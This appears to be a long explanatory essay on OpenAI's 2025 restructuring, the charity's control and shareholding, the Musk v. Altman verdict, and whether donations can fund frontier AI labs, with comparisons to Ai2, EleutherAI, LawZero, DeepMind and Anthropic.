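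The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which was written by campaigners against the original plan, one of whom is a former OpenAI employee.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
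| The charity's power over the company | Management of the whole business | That of a minority shareholder | Appointing directors and approving safety and security decisions |
| Where the mission comes before profit | Everywhere | Nowhere | In safety and security decisions |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| The charity's stake | About 2%, according to a 2023 report | About $30 billion, or 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |
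| Right to profits above the caps | Yes | No | No |

Not For Private Gain concluded that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. The attorneys general seem to have been responsible for most of that improvement, since they required most of the changes the group listed. OpenAI can't drop those requirements without risking legal action.

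### How much control is left

OpenAI says that nothing fundamental has changed. Its *Our structure* states that the charity has always controlled the for-profit and still does, because it appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

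The power to appoint directors is a weaker check if the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of the company. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who wasn't on the company's board within a year, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, apparently still sit on the company board they supervise.

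These nine people must put the mission first when they act as directors of the Foundation, but as directors of the company they must do so only on safety and security. On other matters, they must weigh the mission against the shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could keep the two roles apart, and pointed out that the safety rule doesn't cover lobbying, for example. The scope of the committee's powers depends partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published.

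Other shareholders can also remove directors, but it would be difficult. They need two thirds of the votes, and can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. To remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, Microsoft would have needed about 84% of the votes held by employees and other investors. The Foundation could then have appointed the replacement. The Foundation will be less protected if OpenAI issues new shares and its percentage falls.

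The charity no longer has a special role in governing AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now extend to AGI, which the charity could previously have decided not to sell. The company adopted the Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. But OpenAI left that promise out of the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argued that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

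Supervision may have become stronger in one respect. The attorneys general could always have intervened to protect the charity's purpose, but they now meet regularly with OpenAI's directors and executives. They also get 21 days' notice of any deal that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and can hire experts to examine it at OpenAI's expense.

The Foundation can still veto dangerous products, but it has lost the right to manage the business for the mission's sake. It is uncertain whether the Foundation would use the veto, because the staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023 would have at least as much to lose from a cancelled release, and they now own shares with no limit on their value.

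### Surplus profit or a fixed share

OpenAI was still losing money when it removed the caps, so the charity had never received any surplus. Taylor argued that the new arrangement gave the charity "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it might have waited decades for investors and staff to receive their full returns. Its ordinary shares rise in value with the company, and it can sell some to pay for grants.

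If OpenAI had succeeded on the scale its founders imagined, the charity would have received far more under the caps than under the new structure. The table below uses the $250 billion limit from the January 2026 ruling and assumes the charity would have received everything above it. The table leaves out the charity's small stake under the old structure and the warrant it received under the new one.

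| Total paid out to all owners | Charity's surplus under the caps | Foundation's 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the fixed share is better for the charity only if OpenAI pays out less than about $338 billion in total. The 2025 deal valued the company at $500 billion. Investors who accepted that price presumably expected it to pay out more than that eventually, so by their estimate the charity had probably given up the more valuable right.

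However, the limit was probably no longer $250 billion. Later investors may have had caps of their own, and some of the existing caps were due to rise by 20% a year. If the whole limit had grown at that rate for ten years, it would have reached about $1.5 trillion. The old arrangement would then have been better for the charity only if OpenAI paid out more than about $2.1 trillion. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps in force in 2025, so outsiders can't work out what the charity gave up. Not For Private Gain wrote that the new package would be welcome if it was worth as much as the old rights under the financial projections OpenAI had shared with investors, and a loss for the public if it wasn't.

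Microsoft's side of the exchange is easier to check, and it suggests that investors did well. The caps on its three investments up to 2023 totaled $92 billion, or $104 billion after one 20% increase in the largest cap. After the restructuring, it owned shares worth about $135 billion, with no limit on what they could earn. Some of those shares may have come from later investments, and Microsoft also gave up some of its contractual rights. Even so, the end of the caps was very probably a large gain for Microsoft.

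The Foundation's warrant makes up for part of the loss if OpenAI does extremely well. It gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. Not For Private Gain worried that this would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution. The 26% stake has the same drawback, because the Foundation can halt a model's release but now loses money when it does.

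OpenAI's best reply is that the charity's old right to profits above the caps was worth little without the money to build AGI. If investors would have refused to put in enough capital under the caps, the charity might have been entitled to nearly all of a surplus that didn't exist. OpenAI also reports that the board approved the terms unanimously with independent financial advice. But by then it had raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who knew about the caps, though some had been promised a restructuring. It is therefore unclear how much less OpenAI would have raised if it had kept some kind of limit.

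### What the Foundation owns and gives away

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This included $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. If the Foundation still owned 26% of the company, its shares and rights together were worth about 31% of it. The $167 billion was about 1,250 times the total donations the Foundation received from 2016 to 2021.

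The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of this so far. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, less than the charity spent on research in 2018. Of that, $40.5 million was for 208 community organisations, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The year is not a fair test, since the Foundation received its new shares only in late October.

Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote in March that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The announcements since then include:

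- $100 million for life sciences and curing diseases, in April, as Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, mentions;
- an initial $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI, which Reuters reported in May;
- another $50 million for community organisations.

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The Foundation is therefore keeping its billion-dollar pledge much faster than the 2015 funders kept theirs.

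Even so, $1 billion is only about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the Foundation is exempt because it counts as a public charity. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but has set no date for spending it.

These grants could do a great deal of good, but most have little to do with what donors funded in 2016, a lab that would do AI research for the public, free of the need to make a profit. A grant for Alzheimer's research is a benefit of OpenAI's commercial success, but it doesn't replace that lab. The Foundation's spending on independent tests of AI models is closer to the original purpose.

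### Charitable trust and donor intent

Donors no longer own the money they give to a charity, but the charity can't use it however it likes. If a donor gave money for a particular charitable purpose, the law may treat it as a charitable trust, which means whoever holds the money must use it for that purpose. Donor intent, which is what the donor wanted the gift to achieve, binds the charity only if the donor made it a condition of the gift or if it matches the purpose the charity had publicly declared.

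A donor who gave without conditions usually can't sue the charity over a later disagreement. The state attorney general enforces the charity's purpose on the public's behalf. If donors could sue, every large charity would risk a lawsuit whenever it changed its plans. But a charity's purpose may go undefended if the attorney general is busy or prefers to negotiate.

OpenAI's donors could point to its 2015 announcement, which said it would create value for everyone rather than shareholders, and to its founding certificate, which stated that it did not exist for anyone's private gain. But neither document ruled out a commercial subsidiary. Donors who mainly wanted safe AGI might have approved of OpenAI LP if it was the only way to keep up with Google, but those who wanted a lab without shareholders had good reason to object.

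### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024. The claims that reached the jury were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He told the jury the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity".

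The Daily Journal reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. The comparison reflects how much of the charity's work moved into the company. It describes the money less well, because the charity owns about a quarter of the company, which is worth far more than the charity's original assets ever were. Musk's stronger complaint was about purpose, since the charity's wealth does not give a donor the kind of lab he meant to fund.

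OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk admitted that he had no contract about the terms. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the lawyers also argued he had known about the plans for a for-profit and supported them. Musk replied that he had accepted a for-profit arm, but not one that overshadowed the charity and made its leaders rich.

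That reply is harder to accept because he had seen the terms of OpenAI LP in advance and kept paying the charity's rent for a year and a half after the company opened. However, Brockman's private notes would have helped him argue that the founders' assurances about remaining a nonprofit were false.

It would also have been difficult to trace Musk's money into the company, because the charity had already spent most of it. But the money had paid for software and research, and if the charity then transferred these to the company, Musk could argue that they were still subject to the original purpose.

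The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, without having to choose between these arguments. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that any harm to Musk happened before 2021, The American Bazaar reports, which would put it outside the three-year limit for bringing his claims. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors agreed. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Fortune (2026).

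The verdict is therefore evidence that Musk knew enough to sue several years earlier. His complaint in September 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI also supports this. The verdict doesn't show whether the charity kept its promises or whether Altman and Brockman broke them. The attorneys general's decision not to object in 2025 concerned a different transaction, so it doesn't settle whether the charity got a fair deal in 2019.

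Musk, who had just lost on the question of timing, called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* reports that Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, also thought appeals on this kind of point very rarely succeed because the rule is usually clear. There was no public sign of a ruling on an appeal by early December 2026. If Musk won an appeal, the most likely result would be further proceedings on his claims, which could finally lead to a decision on what OpenAI owed its donors.

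## Whether the case is a fair test of donation funding

Many people have concluded from how little OpenAI's donors gave that no frontier AI lab can survive on donations.

A single case can support a general rule if it was unusually favourable. If OpenAI had every advantage in raising donations and still fell short, a charity with fewer advantages would presumably fall short too. But if OpenAI raised little because of problems specific to it, another lab might do much better.

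### What a fair test would need

To find out how much donors will give a frontier lab, somebody has to ask them for the full amount and collect what they promise. The lab's leaders also have to avoid a fight over who is in charge, because it could scare donors off. Finally, there should be similar labs to compare it with. OpenAI did badly on most of this:

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
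| Leaders ask donors for the sum they need | They aimed for $100 million in 2018, or 1% of the $10 billion estimate | No |
| The charity calls in its pledges | There is no sign that anyone asked for the missing $867 million | No |
| Nobody is fighting over control | The biggest donor stopped his quarterly gifts during such a fight | No |
| Similar labs exist for comparison | There were few in 2019, but there are several now | Partly |

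The three failures probably all reduced donations, so the $133.2 million OpenAI received is closer to the minimum donors would have given than to the maximum.

If the funders had paid the whole $1 billion, and OpenAI's hardware spending had started at $18 million in the year to mid-2018 and quadrupled every year, the money would, by a rough calculation, have run out in early 2021, or a little earlier if it also had to cover salaries. OpenAI could then have finished GPT-3 as an ordinary charity, provided somebody was willing to build the supercomputer. But its hardware for the year to mid-2022 would have cost more than $4 billion.

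The flaws in the test matter a great deal if the question is whether donors can give hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less if it is whether they can give tens of billions. The $10 billion estimate was 75 times what donors gave. A better campaign might have doubled or tripled donations, and collecting every pledge would have multiplied them by 7.5, but either would still have left the total far short of $10 billion.

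The date of the test matters too. Irpan noticed in March 2019 that the people who accepted OpenAI's reasons for taking investors mostly thought AGI had a serious chance ("at least 5%") of arriving soon. Donors were probably divided similarly. Someone who declined to donate in 2018 because AGI sounded like science fiction might have donated after using ChatGPT. But donors now have less reason to give, because they can see that investors will pay.

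### The case for the general conclusion

OpenAI had advantages that few charities can match. Musk was one of the best-known entrepreneurs in the world, and Sutskever had turned down $6 million a year from Google, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. OpenAI's program had beaten top players at Dota 2 a few months before the 2018 fundraising drive. Even so, the charity raised just under $50 million in its best year, and investors put in more than $1.1 billion the year after.

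Sutskever told the jury that the search for donations had some "reasonable success", but that everyone agreed a for-profit was the way forward. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he said. His stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, so he gained from the decision he was defending. But he has fallen out with Altman and Brockman and runs a competing lab, which makes him a more credible witness for OpenAI than its own executives.

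Gifts of computing were also limited. WIRED reports that Nadella testified Microsoft could not keep giving OpenAI discounts "once the bill started going up".

The founders who fell out over OpenAI's structure have since turned to investors to fund their new labs. Musk started xAI in 2023 and raised billions of dollars. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of opening in 2024. Dario Amodei and six others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which had investors from its first year. Other well-known researchers have done the same. Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation with Google as an investor and cloud provider, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In China, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also for-profit companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Company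 Structure and Mandate* (2026).

None of these founders seems to have asked donors for the money first. Their choices are good evidence of what experienced people expected donors to say, but they don't count as further failed attempts. Some of them had learned at OpenAI what to expect from donors, so treating each founder's opinion as separate evidence would partly double-count OpenAI's experience.

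A better argument is that no real fundraising campaign could pass the test in the table. Anyone who gives enough to support a frontier lab will probably want a say in running it, and the lab will depend on that person's goodwill. If so, Musk's withdrawal was a normal risk of relying on very large gifts, and a future lab should expect the same risk. Leaders who fail to raise $100 million will also rarely ask for $10 billion, so the condition that they ask for the full sum may never be met either.

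Commentators often state the general conclusion about donation funding as if OpenAI had established it. Lawfare, explaining the leaders' reasoning in 2019, describes donations as "a poor strategy for such a capital-intensive endeavor", even if they run to millions of dollars. That may be true of donations in the millions, but the case doesn't show whether donors would have given billions, because nobody asked them to.

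### The case against it

The simplest objection is that OpenAI is a single, unusual case. One donor had supplied about two thirds of its cash by late 2017, and he left after failing to get control. Almost any charity would struggle after that, whatever it worked on. OpenAI's fundraising was also a poor test of how much donors would give, because fundraisers like Brockman were hoping for shares in a company.

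Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, says in *Could anything but profit steer AI* that it is possible to build big things with nonprofit money alone. He also says that AI was a risky investment in OpenAI's early years but is now "traditional investment in something we know works". If he is right about the early years, it is a little surprising that investors took the risk rather than philanthropists, who are supposed to be good at funding long shots because they don't need their money back.

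But few of OpenAI's critics argue that donations would have been enough. The campaigners who opposed its restructuring wrote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI "believed it needed more capital than it could raise in donations". They neither accepted nor challenged that belief, and concentrated on who would control the company. Even Musk testified that he had no problem with the 2019 and 2021 investments because the returns were capped, Piedmont Exedra reports.

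The other common objection is that OpenAI needed billions only because it wanted to keep up with Google. This does little to weaken the claim about frontier labs, because a lab is at the frontier only if it keeps up with the best of the others, and how much that costs depends on what the richest competitors spend. In 2016 OpenAI could do respected research on $11.2 million. If companies had never spent much more than that, donors might still be funding frontier labs today.

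### Labs that live on donations

Three nonprofits that build AI models make useful comparisons. The table also includes DeepMind and Anthropic, which had investors from the start:

| Lab | Where the money came from | How much | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Paul Allen and his estate, then also government and companies | $152 million over five years from its largest recent award | Far behind |
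| EleutherAI | Donated computing, then gifts and grants | No reliable total | Very far behind |
| LawZero | Foundations and rich individuals | More than $35 million by August 2025, plus computing | Not trying to match it |
| DeepMind | Private investors, then Google | £2 million early on; Google paid $600 million to buy it | At the frontier |
| Anthropic | Investors who shared its aims, then also Amazon and Google | $124 million in its first round, $7 billion in a year by 2024 | At the frontier |

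Ai2 is the closest example of what OpenAI might have become if it had kept relying on donations. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in Seattle in 2014, a year before OpenAI and with much the same mission, as AP points out. It has relied mostly on funding from Allen and then his estate, and has had no public fight over control like OpenAI's with Musk. It employs about 200 people, compared with OpenAI's 113 in 2018. By 2018 standards, it would be a large and well-funded lab.

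Frontier models cost far more to build now than they did then. In 2025 Ai2 won a five-year award to build open models for scientists. According to Jon Peddie Research, $75 million of it is from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, and $77 million is from Nvidia, in money and equipment. The award comes to about $30 million a year, almost exactly what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2018. At the rate OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, the whole award would last about 27 hours. About half of it is also taxpayer money rather than donations. When it announced the award, the NSF wrote that the cost of powerful models had grown beyond the budgets of university labs and federally funded researchers.

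Ai2 has sometimes come close to the frontier by building on models that others paid to train, which a charity can do only while some company is willing to give its models away. AP reported that Ai2's Tulu 3 405B rivalled models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on several benchmarks. But Ai2 had started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained and released for anyone to use, and had done only the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Stanford's AI Index estimated that training Llama 3.1 had cost Meta about $170 million, more than Ai2's entire five-year award.

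In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's models until 2026, called them "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with other models of the same size. He also thought that fully open methods for the later stages of training were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further back. Ai2's latest release, on 1 December 2026, was a research assistant with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Small models have improved enormously since then, so the comparison gives an idea of the scale of Ai2's work but is a poor guide to quality.

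Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in 2026 because he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". This is the best statement of the general conclusion from outside OpenAI, because Hilf runs a charity and has no shares to defend. But he said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money, not that donors had refused to pay. Ai2 has since taken about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits from Google for a climate model, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool for climate projections* (Bishop, 2026). A donor might well prefer funding a project like that to helping Ai2 slightly narrow its gap with the leading labs.

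EleutherAI had much less money. It began in 2020 as volunteers who met online and wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave gave it computing power, and in 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. It became a nonprofit institute in 2023, with backing from several technology companies, and turned mainly to studying how models work and the data they learn from. In 2025 it helped release a large collection of openly licensed text and two small models trained on it, which performed about as well as Meta's small models of 2023. EleutherAI has been influential, and researchers everywhere use its tools for testing models, but it stopped trying to build the most advanced models years ago.

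LawZero is newer and avoids some of OpenAI's problems. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched it in Montreal in June 2025. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that it had nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio expected this to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That is about $20 million a year, which is what Musk alone had agreed to give OpenAI in 2016.

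LawZero has no public dispute over control and no known plan to issue shares, so in some ways it tests donors' willingness to give more cleanly than OpenAI did. But it asked for far less than a frontier lab costs, so it can't show the most that donors would give. Its funding suggests that some donors were put off by OpenAI in particular, or by AI as it was in 2017. Musk complained that year that Bill Gates wouldn't even visit. Eight years later, the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant of undisclosed size (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

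### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's history suggests that companies can have trouble raising money for AI research too. DeepMind was a company from its founding in 2010, and Peter Thiel provided £1.4 million of its first £2 million, according to the article *DeepMind and Google*. By late 2012 he had stopped investing, partly because DeepMind had become too expensive. The LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, describes how a growing shortage of money and a dislike of fundraising led Hassabis to sell to Google in January 2014.

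Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return on the sale. DeepMind got what Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) calls "a parent company that prints cash", but lost its independence. Its founders later spent years asking Google for more freedom, with a nonprofit structure as one idea, but Google turned them down in 2021. Selling shares to a few rich individuals had not been enough to keep DeepMind independent, even at 2014 prices.

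Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's finances from the inside. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, recalled that they had asked themselves, "should we be a nonprofit?" They chose a public benefit corporation because it could have investors and issue shares while giving the founders some protection if they put safety ahead of profit. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), she said they had been lucky to find investors who liked this arrangement.

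Neither explanation mentions OpenAI's difficulty in raising donations. TIME reports that Anthropic's founders wanted to do things differently because of their time at OpenAI, but the differences it describes are about who governs the company. These accounts give little support for citing Anthropic as a lab that learned from OpenAI that donors won't pay. Its founders may have believed that, but they also wanted the freedom to sell products and to offer their staff shares.

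Anthropic's first investors are a more informative comparison. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the company's first round raised $124 million in May 2021, nearly as much as OpenAI's charity had received in its whole history. Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Four years later, LawZero's first donors included Tallinn, Schmidt's foundation and the grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz. Anthropic's first round raised about four times as much as LawZero's donors gave at its launch.

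The comparison is rough, because the two groups only partly overlap and LawZero may not have wanted more money. Still, it fits Brockman's report in 2018 that the same people were willing to donate some money and to invest much more. Even people who don't care about getting richer have a respectable reason to prefer investing, since a profitable investment leaves them with more money to give away later.

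Even mission-driven investors didn't have enough money for long. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, bought most of Anthropic's second round in 2022. Anthropic's first two rounds together raised about $700 million. FTX collapsed that November, and TIME reports that by the middle of 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. If FTX had survived, Anthropic might have turned to Amazon and Google more slowly, but it could hardly have avoided taking their money.

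### Three claims about donations

People who say that donations can't fund a frontier lab may mean that donors can't start one, that they can't keep one at the frontier, or that they can't usefully pay for safety research at all. The evidence is very different for each.

OpenAI is the best evidence that donors can start a frontier lab. Donors paid for its first three years, including the Dota 2 program and most of the work that led to GPT-2. It is less clear that donors could do the same today, because starting a lab has become more expensive. DeepMind started with £2 million, OpenAI spent $11.2 million in its first year, and Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round. A few very rich donors could still pay $124 million, but a lab starting in 2026 would probably need much more to catch up.

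It is doubtful that donations could keep a lab at the frontier. No donation-funded lab is there now, although Ai2 has had a loyal donor, good researchers and more than a decade to try. DeepMind and Anthropic needed backing from the largest technology companies even though they could sell shares. This evidence is stronger than anything in OpenAI's own fundraising record, because it doesn't depend on how Musk behaved or what Brockman wanted. It isn't proof, since Ai2 never asked donors for billions either. But anyone who thinks donations could be enough has to explain who would give several billion dollars a year rather than invest it.

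Donors can pay for safety research, and LawZero is doing some of it. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. One use would be to estimate how likely an action by another company's AI agent is to cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high. According to Bengio's website, he and his colleagues have also published a formal argument that such a system could honestly predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. Mathematical work like this depends much more on researchers than on computers.

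Whether this is enough depends on how much safety research needs the newest models. Anthropic's founders think it does need them. In the 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said that a model with 5 billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets the answer right 70 or 80% of the time. If dangerous abilities appear as suddenly as arithmetic did, researchers who study only small models will miss them. Daniela Amodei added that larger models sometimes gave false answers that were harder to catch than a small model's confused ones.

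This is a good reason for some safety researchers to work with frontier models, but they don't all have to train their own. They can study models that companies release, or work with a company that gives them access. Lambert accepts that some research needs vast amounts of computing, but he thinks it "very myopic" to believe that only work inside the frontier labs matters. He found graduate students at a leading university building on Ai2's models, even though those models were far behind the frontier.

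Donor-funded researchers do give up some independence by relying on companies, which can withdraw access or attach conditions. LawZero's costs may not stay low, because it wants to train its own capable models. In July 2026 it accepted donated computing from Nvidia and described it as essential for training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). OpenAI also accepted gifts of computing in its early years, but by 2017 it needed more than any supplier would give away.
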